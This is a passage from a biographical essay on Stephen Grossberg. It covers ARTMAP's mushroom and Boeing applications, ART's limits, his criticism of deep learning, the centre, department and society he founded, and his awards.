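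Carpenter and her co-authors tested ARTMAP on 8,124 mushroom descriptions based on a field guide, 51.8 per cent of which were of edible mushrooms. Each description covered 22 features, such as odour and cap colour. They trained the network on randomly chosen examples and tested it on the rest, ten times for each condition. The network always gave an answer with baseline vigilance at 0, but at 0.7 it gave none when an input matched no category well enough. The table gives average percentages on the test examples and the range in the number of input categories.

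| Training examples | Vigilance 0: correct / wrong | Categories | Vigilance 0.7: correct / wrong / no answer | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1 / 26.9 | 1–5 | 41.1 / 0.4 / 58.5 | 3–5 |
| 125 | 95.6 / 4.4 | 5–14 | 83.1 / 0.7 / 16.1 | 33–37 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 7–18 | 99.4 / 0.04 / 0.5 | 53–66 |
| 4,000 | 100 / 0 | 11–22 | 100 / 0 / 0.02 | 61–73 |

The higher setting nearly eliminated wrong answers, even after five examples, but it left many mushrooms unclassified early on and produced several times as many categories. These drawbacks are worth accepting if people will eat the mushrooms, since a wrong answer could poison them.

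An earlier program, STAGGER, had reached its best score of 95 per cent after 1,000 examples. ARTMAP learned faster, but the benchmark is easy. The single rule that a mushroom is edible only if it smells of almond, anise or nothing correctly classifies 98.5 per cent of the database.

People can read ARTMAP's categories directly to see why the network gave an answer. In one run with 125 training examples, a category for poisonous mushrooms specified just five of the 22 features. But the reason for an answer depends partly on which examples the network was trained on. That run produced nine categories and was 96.4 per cent accurate, while a run with a different 125 examples produced four categories and was 96.0 per cent accurate.

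Fuzzy ARTMAP, published in 1992, extended the method to features with any value between 0 and 1. Where ART 1 keeps the features that the input and template share, the fuzzy version keeps the smaller of their two values for each feature. It also usually represents each feature by two numbers, its value and one minus its value. If a category accepts the values 0.3 and 0.5, coded as (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), its template becomes (0.3, 0.5). The first number is the lowest value the category has accepted, and one minus the second is the highest. With several features, each category is a box that grows to enclose its members.

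*Comparative Performance Measures of Fuzzy ARTMAP, Learned Vector Quantization, and Back Propagation* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Iizuka, 1992) compared the three methods on handwritten characters. Fuzzy ARTMAP needed far fewer passes through the training data than the other two, and a vote among fuzzy ARTMAP networks gave the highest recognition rates. Two of ART's developers ran this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

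### Finding aircraft parts at Boeing

The best-documented industrial use of ART was at Boeing. The company had so many parts in its database that engineers sometimes designed a new one without knowing that a similar part existed, the newspaper Journal American (1991) reported. Shape was the best description of a part, but ordinary software was poor at searching by shape.

In *An Industrial Application to Neural Networks to Reusable Design*, Wunsch, Escobedo and colleagues showed that ART 1 could group aircraft parts into families and then find the family most similar to a new part. The inputs were bit maps, grids of ones and zeros generated from computer drawings of the parts. Detailed drawings made these grids very large, so in *An Application of Neural Networks to Group Technology*, Caudell and Smith adapted the algorithm to work directly on compressed versions.

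Smith, Escobedo and colleagues reported in *A deployed engineering design retrieval system using neural networks* (1997) that the system was in production at Boeing. Wunsch, who worked on the project, says Boeing used it for structures in the 777 airliner. The task suited ART well because a company keeps adding parts and doesn't want to rebuild its whole index each time. Grossberg mentioned in 1993 that Carpenter also consulted for Boeing, but he didn't say on what.

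### Order, vigilance and noise

The order of the inputs can change the categories that an ART network forms. One example is an ART 1 network with a vigilance of 0.5 that tries its existing categories before it creates a new one. If it receives 11000, then 01100, then 00110, the first two inputs share a category, whose template shrinks to 01000, and the third gets its own. In the reverse order, 00110 and 01100 share a category and 11000 gets its own. Showing the inputs again doesn't remove the difference.

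Vigilance is also hard to choose. ART doesn't require the user to specify the number of clusters in advance, as many clustering methods do, but Brito da Silva and colleagues point out that choosing a vigilance value is just as difficult.

Noisy data cause a further problem for ARTMAP. If someone labels a poisonous mushroom as edible, the network may create a new category just to reproduce the mistake. Fast learning makes this worse because one mislabeled example can be enough. On a large, noisy data set, the categories can multiply until the network is storing exceptions instead of learning general patterns.

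Researchers have developed dozens of variants, many aimed at these weaknesses. Users can train several networks on different orderings of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Dual vigilance fuzzy ART has a strict setting for forming small categories and a looser one for joining them into clusters. Gaussian ARTMAP, by Grossberg's student James Williamson, replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions, which reduces the influence of stray examples. Boosted ARTMAP and μARTMAP allow some training errors in order to form fewer categories. These changes help, but several give the user more settings to choose. In 2019 Brito da Silva and colleagues still listed input order and how to adjust vigilance among ART's open problems.

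### Models of seeing and moving

Other colleagues worked with Grossberg on parts of the brain that supply ART's inputs or act on its results. In 1985 he and Ennio Mingolla published a model of how the visual system completes edges. When units detect edges that line up on both sides of a gap, their combined signals activate units in between. This explains why people see a triangle's whole outline when only its corners are marked. Grossberg and his colleagues later patented the model as a method for computer vision.

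Grossberg and Daniel Bullock modelled reaching movements in 1988. The model calculates the difference between each muscle's present length and its target length, then changes the length at a rate equal to this difference multiplied by a "go" signal shared by all the muscles. A muscle with twice as far to go therefore moves twice as fast, so all the muscles finish together. A stronger go signal speeds up the whole movement without changing its path. Grossberg and Michael Kuperstein also wrote a 1986 book on eye movements.

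The 800-page *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain* (2021) brings this work together for readers without technical training. It also develops Grossberg's proposal, which he has made since the 1970s, that all conscious states are resonant states. Wunsch writes that experiments have confirmed scores of ART's predictions, including all those about its basic mechanisms. That would be a remarkable record, but Wunsch was writing a birthday tribute, and the summaries he recommends are Grossberg's own.

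### The argument with deep learning

Grossberg has long argued that ART succeeds where backpropagation fails. In 1993 he told Anderson and Rosenfeld that backpropagation suits problems where the data don't vary too much, there aren't too many inputs, and learning can be slow and off-line. In *Explainable AI*, a mailing-list announcement of a 2020 paper, he wrote that deep learning, which uses backpropagation to train networks with many layers, has foundational problems of "reliability and trustworthiness". The paper argues that such networks are unreliable because part of their memory can collapse at any stage of learning, and untrustworthy because nobody can explain their answers.

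In July 2025, Grossberg extended the argument to language models in a *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* paper on "how our brains learn large language models and their meanings". ChatSOME, his alternative to ChatGPT, is named for "self-organizing meaning". In this model, a learner connects words with the scenes and emotions that accompany them, much as a child does while talking with an adult, and ART circuits keep the connections stable. *Your Creative Brain and AI* (2026) presents his ideas about art, music and language to general readers. According to the publisher's description, which Grossberg reproduces on his website, the book also explains the "flaws" of AI algorithms that don't work as human minds do.

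The limits he claimed for backpropagation in 1993 have not held up well. Language models trained with it on enormous and extremely varied collections of text now write working software and prove new theorems. He was more accurate about slow, off-line learning. Developers still do most of the training before release, and a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it.

The charge of catastrophic forgetting is partly right. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used backpropagation to teach a network sums that involved adding one, then sums that involved adding two, and the network quickly lost the first set. Large language models can also lose abilities when developers train them further, but the loss is not inevitable and is at least partly predictable. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Models that learned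 by trying answers and receiving rewards kept more of their earlier abilities than models that learned to copy example answers, even when both did equally well on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how much training had changed the model's behaviour on the new task. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old material into the new training data. None of these methods offers a guarantee like ART 1's, though a model can be useful without one.

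"Unexplainable" overstates a real problem. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often selected possible rhymes before it began the second line, and the researchers could change the line by altering the internal activity that represented those words. But their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. ARTMAP's mushroom categories are much easier to read, partly because people had already reduced each mushroom to 22 named features. An ART network that learned from raw text or images would start without such labels.

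The larger difficulty for Grossberg's case is scale. ART's published successes include sorting thousands of examples into categories and finding similar parts in a company's database. Nobody appears to have shown that ChatSOME, or any other ART network, can hold a general conversation or write software. This may partly reflect how little money and computing power ART has received compared with deep learning, but there is also a technical reason to doubt that ART would keep its advantages at a larger scale. ART 1 protects old knowledge by letting only one category learn at a time. A language model spreads what it learns across weights that many tasks share, which makes forgetting more likely but also lets it apply knowledge from one subject to another. An ART network would probably need to spread its knowledge in a similar way to handle language well, and Brito da Silva and colleagues list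 distributed representations as another of the theory's open problems.

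## The institutions he founded and the honours he received

For years Grossberg had trouble finding a journal that would consider his work. He recalled in *Towards building a neural networks community* that editors at *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* routinely returned his papers without review because they did not publish "that sort of thing". He replied that it made little sense to publish data but not the articles that could explain them. Both journals later published many papers by him and other modellers.

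Around 1980, students still had no clear place to learn neural modelling, which drew on psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and computer science but belonged to none of them. Grossberg and Carpenter started with small conferences attached to the meetings of established bodies such as the American Mathematical Society and the Psychonomic Society. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation helped to pay for the conferences.

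### From a centre to a department

After the Sloan Foundation began making grants in cognitive science, Grossberg, who had already won two Sloan fellowships, telephoned to ask whether he could apply. As he told Anderson and Rosenfeld, the foundation answered that it gave these grants only to centres. He saw that founding a centre would also let him work with people from several disciplines without changing departments. He won a centre grant based on his projects with Carpenter, Michael Cohen, Michael Kuperstein and others, and the Center for Adaptive Systems opened at Boston University.

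Grossberg dated the centre to 1981 in the interview and to 1982 in his editorial. Both dates may be right, because he was discussing the grant in the interview, and in the editorial he mentioned a permanent charter from the university's trustees, which could have come a year later.

The centre trained postdoctoral researchers, but Grossberg concluded that even gifted ones had come to the subject too late to get a broad education in it. After several years of negotiation, the university let him start a graduate programme in Cognitive and Neural Systems in 1988. It became a full department in 1991 according to the editorial, or about a year earlier according to the interview. He credited John Silber, the president who had settled his tenure case, and Dennis Berkey, who served as dean and provost. Carpenter was the centre's founding co-director and ran the department's graduate studies.

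The department offered 18 courses for graduate students and advanced undergraduates. Each covered the psychological and neurobiological data, theoretical concepts, mathematical models and computing methods for one area of biological intelligence. Students also took courses in other departments. Grossberg found that students who arrived interested in technology often became the best modellers of biology, and vice versa, so he tried to make it easy to move between the two.

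By July 1993 the department had fifty doctoral students and up to thirty master's students, in a subject that had no degree programme at the university six years earlier. The master's students all had full-time jobs, at places such as Raytheon and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the department taught many courses one evening a week.

Grossberg also gained an endowed chair in these years, the Wang Professorship. The computer company Wang Laboratories funded it in 1988, according to *Appointment of Professor David Boas as Arthur G.B. Metcalf Chair* (Morrison, 2022), a memo from the university's provost. Boston University's *Two BU Named Professorships, Last Awarded Decades Ago, Have New Occupants* dates the chair's last appointment before 2022 to George H. W. Bush's first year as president, 1989 or the first weeks of 1990. Grossberg was probably the first holder. He retired in about 2019, and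 the cryptographer Ran Canetti succeeded him in 2022, though Grossberg's website still lists him as Wang Professor.

### San Diego and the new society

In 1983 Robert Hecht-Nielsen and two colleagues held a week-long meeting on neural modelling in Scottsdale, Arizona. Grossberg lectured every morning, and the other leading modellers spoke in the afternoons. About fifty people came, which seemed a large number at the time.

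Four years later, almost 2,000 people attended the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego. Hecht-Nielsen and Bart Kosko proposed it to the local section of IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers, and asked Grossberg to be general chairman because his work had strongly influenced theirs. According to Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, IEEE did not allow its local sections to sponsor international conferences, so it formed a Neural Networks Committee to make the event legitimate. With almost no budget for developing the programme, Grossberg and Carpenter stuffed thousands of brochures into envelopes themselves. When their post office refused to stamp the envelopes on Christmas Eve 1986, they spent the afternoon licking stamps.

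Their work helped make the conference possible, but it doesn't explain why forty times as many people came as in 1983. Marks, an electrical engineer who was an officer of the new IEEE committee, attributes the surge of interest in the late 1980s largely to Hopfield, and also mentions the 1986 paper on backpropagation by David Rumelhart and his co-authors. Grossberg was therefore building institutions for a field that was growing partly because of two methods for which he disputed the credit.

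Grossberg used his plenary lecture in San Diego to announce the International Neural Network Society (INNS). He wanted the society to elect its leaders democratically, although he became its first president and invited the first board of governors. At its first annual meeting, in Boston in 1988, he reported that 3,071 people from 38 countries had joined during the fourteen months of his presidency. A figure of 3,700 also circulates for the same period, but 3,071 is the better one to use because he gave it as an exact count. In his editorial, he listed engineers as the largest professional group, at 27 per cent, but his percentages for all the professions add up to only 75.

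The society and IEEE merged their annual meetings in 1989 to form the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. In January 1991 the IEEE side voted to end the partnership after the 1992 meeting, citing violations of the written agreement. Marks was president of IEEE's neural networks council at the time, so his history gives one side's view, and he doesn't specify the violations. The two organisations later settled the dispute and resumed the joint conferences. Grossberg didn't mention the dispute in his editorial, but in 1993 he told Anderson and Rosenfeld that the society had only partly succeeded in getting the field's cliques to cooperate.

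### The journal and the money

Grossberg also founded the journal *Neural Networks*, which he dates to 1987, and edited it until his seventy-first birthday, on 31 December 2010. It became the official journal of INNS and later of the European and Japanese societies too. After years of rejections, he had a journal where his kind of paper was welcome, and its first volume included his own 45-page review of the field. IEEE started a competing journal in March 1990 and published ten of the 35 full papers it received for the first issue.

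Government funding for the field increased in the same period, and Grossberg claims some of the credit. In 1985 he began a year of lectures at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT defence research centre. Several group leaders there had heard him speak about vision and thought his models might help them process data from laser radar and infrared sensors. He says the lectures inspired the laboratory to start a national study of neural networks for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and that this study had a large effect on funding.

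An IEEE biography of Grossberg repeats the claim but cites his own editorial. Marks records only that DARPA published its study in 1988. The lectures may well have mattered, since the laboratory was involved and the timing fits. But interest was rising quickly by then, and DARPA had other reasons to look into the subject. A planning document from the laboratory could show how much the lectures contributed.

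His largest later project was the Center of Excellence for Learning in Education, Science, and Technology. In 2004 the National Science Foundation announced $36.5 million for this and two other centres that would study how humans, animals and machines learn. Grossberg directed the centre until 2009. According to Boston University, the centre used models of how the brain adapts and learns to design better technologies. He also ran an annual conference on cognitive and neural systems from 1997 to 2013.

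### The end of the department

Boston University closed the Department of Cognitive and Neural Systems in 2011. In its announcement, the university praised the department as "unique and pathbreaking" and called it Grossberg's brainchild. It said it was closing the department because its influence had become too wide for one small department to contain, and because many other departments now had faculty with the same expertise. The dean, Virginia Sapiro, therefore decided to replace it with a research centre that would connect these people.

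The new Center for Computational Neuroscience and Neural Technologies, or CompNet, moved into the department's old premises at 677 Beacon Street. Barbara Shinn-Cunningham, a biomedical engineer, directed it, with the mathematician Nancy Kopell as co-director. The department's faculty and researchers formed its core. Daniel Bullock, who had worked with Grossberg on the model of reaching, took over the doctoral programme so that existing students could finish. The programme no longer admits new students, according to Boston University's bulletin page *Cognitive & Neural Systems* (2010), last revised in 2021.

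The university's second reason is plausible, though it applies better to research than to teaching. Computational neuroscience had spread widely since 1991, and a separate department can cut its members off from colleagues who do similar work elsewhere. But only months earlier, Grossberg had written that most of the newer interdisciplinary departments still had no systematic curriculum in neural modelling. He considered the department's 18 courses its "jewel". A research centre could keep the faculty together, but the university was giving up the degree programme that those courses served. The announcement included no figures on enrolment or cost, so it is hard to judge whether the stated reasons were the main ones.

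### How he ran his group

In a post to the mailing list after the 2024 Nobel Prize, Grossberg mentioned that he had trained over 100 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty members. Sara Solla replied with an account of her visit to his group in the late 1980s or early 1990s. She said he supervised every word on every slide that anyone in the group showed in an invited talk, and that people were under heavy pressure to present his view of things. She said she had never before seen "a scientific group run as a cult", and in her view he had trained 100 people by teaching them not to think for themselves. Grossberg answered her reply point by point.

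Grossberg replied that Solla was describing devoted teaching as something ugly. Nobody had taught him how to write a paper or give a talk, so he had developed a method for his own students. They chose a topic together, read hundreds of articles about it and discussed what mechanisms might explain the results. He encouraged students to propose their own ideas, many of which failed when tested against more data. He said all his students had found the positions they wanted, about half in universities and half in engineering, technology and AI. He also asked how Solla could know how the group worked when she had not been there.

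She had been there, though only as a visitor, and Grossberg didn't deny checking the slides. In 1993, long before this argument, he told Anderson and Rosenfeld that MIT had given its young lecturers no help with their teaching, and that his department now gave doctoral students one-to-one training in teaching. A visitor could easily have seen such close coaching as control, and some students may have too.

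It is harder to tell whether his students learned to think independently. Their good jobs don't show that they did, because a well-trained student can still follow the supervisor's line. James Williamson's Gaussian ARTMAP is some evidence that they did, although it improved on one of Grossberg's own models. In a birthday tribute, Wunsch calls Grossberg one of the most important mentors of his career and praises his generosity, but he doesn't describe daily life in the Boston group. Accounts from former students, especially those who disagreed with Grossberg, would be more useful than either side's recollections.

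### Awards

Grossberg received his first major award from engineers in July 1991, when the IEEE Neural Networks Council presented its first Pioneer Awards to him, Teuvo Kohonen and Bernard Widrow for contributions made at least fifteen years before. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society's *Neural Networks Pioneers Award Winners* lists Hopfield as a recipient in 1997 and Hinton in 1998. Paul Werbos received the award in 1995 for the "original discovery" of backpropagation. IEEE had therefore recognised the earlier work in both of the credit disputes that Grossberg raised in 2024, decades before the Nobel committee made its choice.

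Three later awards are also confirmed by the bodies that gave them, in the Society of Experimental Psychologists' *2015 Awards* (2015), IEEE's awards booklet (2017) and the list of past winners kept by the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Boston University's *Professor Steve Grossberg wins 2019 Hebb Award* confirms that prize, and the IEEE biography lists the Helmholtz Award. The reasons in the table for these two awards are the general purposes that INNS gives for them. The evidence for the PROSE book award comes from Grossberg's own website.

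| Year | Award | Given by | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Neural Networks Pioneer Award | IEEE Neural Networks Council | Dynamic models of learning and memory |
| 2003 | Hermann von Helmholtz Award | INNS | Outstanding contributions to research in perception |
| 2015 | Norman Anderson Lifetime Achievement Award | Society of Experimental Psychologists | Theoretical research on how brains give rise to minds, and foundational work in computational neuroscience and connectionist cognitive science |
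| 2017 | Frank Rosenblatt Award | IEEE | Contributions to understanding cognition and behaviour and imitating them in technology |
| 2019 | Donald O. Hebb Award | INNS | Outstanding contributions to research in biological learning |
| 2022 | Lotfi A. Zadeh Pioneer Award | IEEE SMC | The same as in 2017, with the contributions now described as "seminal" |
| 2022 | PROSE Award in Neuroscience | Association of American Publishers | The book *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain* |

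Some of these awards are more independent than others. Grossberg founded INNS and was still editing its journal when it gave him the Helmholtz Award. He may not have influenced the choice, but a society has obvious reasons to honour its founder. The psychologists' award is stronger evidence of his standing because it came from an older society in a field whose journals had once rejected his work. However, part of that society's description of his work matches his website almost word for word, so the description is weaker evidence than the decision to honour him.

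### "Father of AI"

Grossberg's own publicity praises him more highly than any of these citations. The back cover of *Your Creative Brain and AI*, which he reproduces on his website, describes him as "often called the FATHER OF AI" for introducing the modern neural network paradigm as a college freshman in 1957, and says people have also called him the Newton and Einstein of the mind. In 2024 he told the mailing list that his colleagues used the first title. Solla replied that she had never heard anyone use it. "As an acolyte of Hopfield, you wouldn't," he answered, without naming anyone who did. In October 2025 a podcast used both titles in the name of an episode about him, at least a year after he had begun promoting the first one himself.

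The reason given for the title is weak even if his dates are right, because the McCulloch–Pitts neuron and Dartmouth's summer project on artificial intelligence both came before he reached college. Grossberg told Anderson and Rosenfeld that AI was "barely formed" in 1957, which is fair, but others had already begun work on it. The Society of Experimental Psychologists called him "a major pioneer" of theoretical research on how brains give rise to minds, a description that does not require him to have been first.
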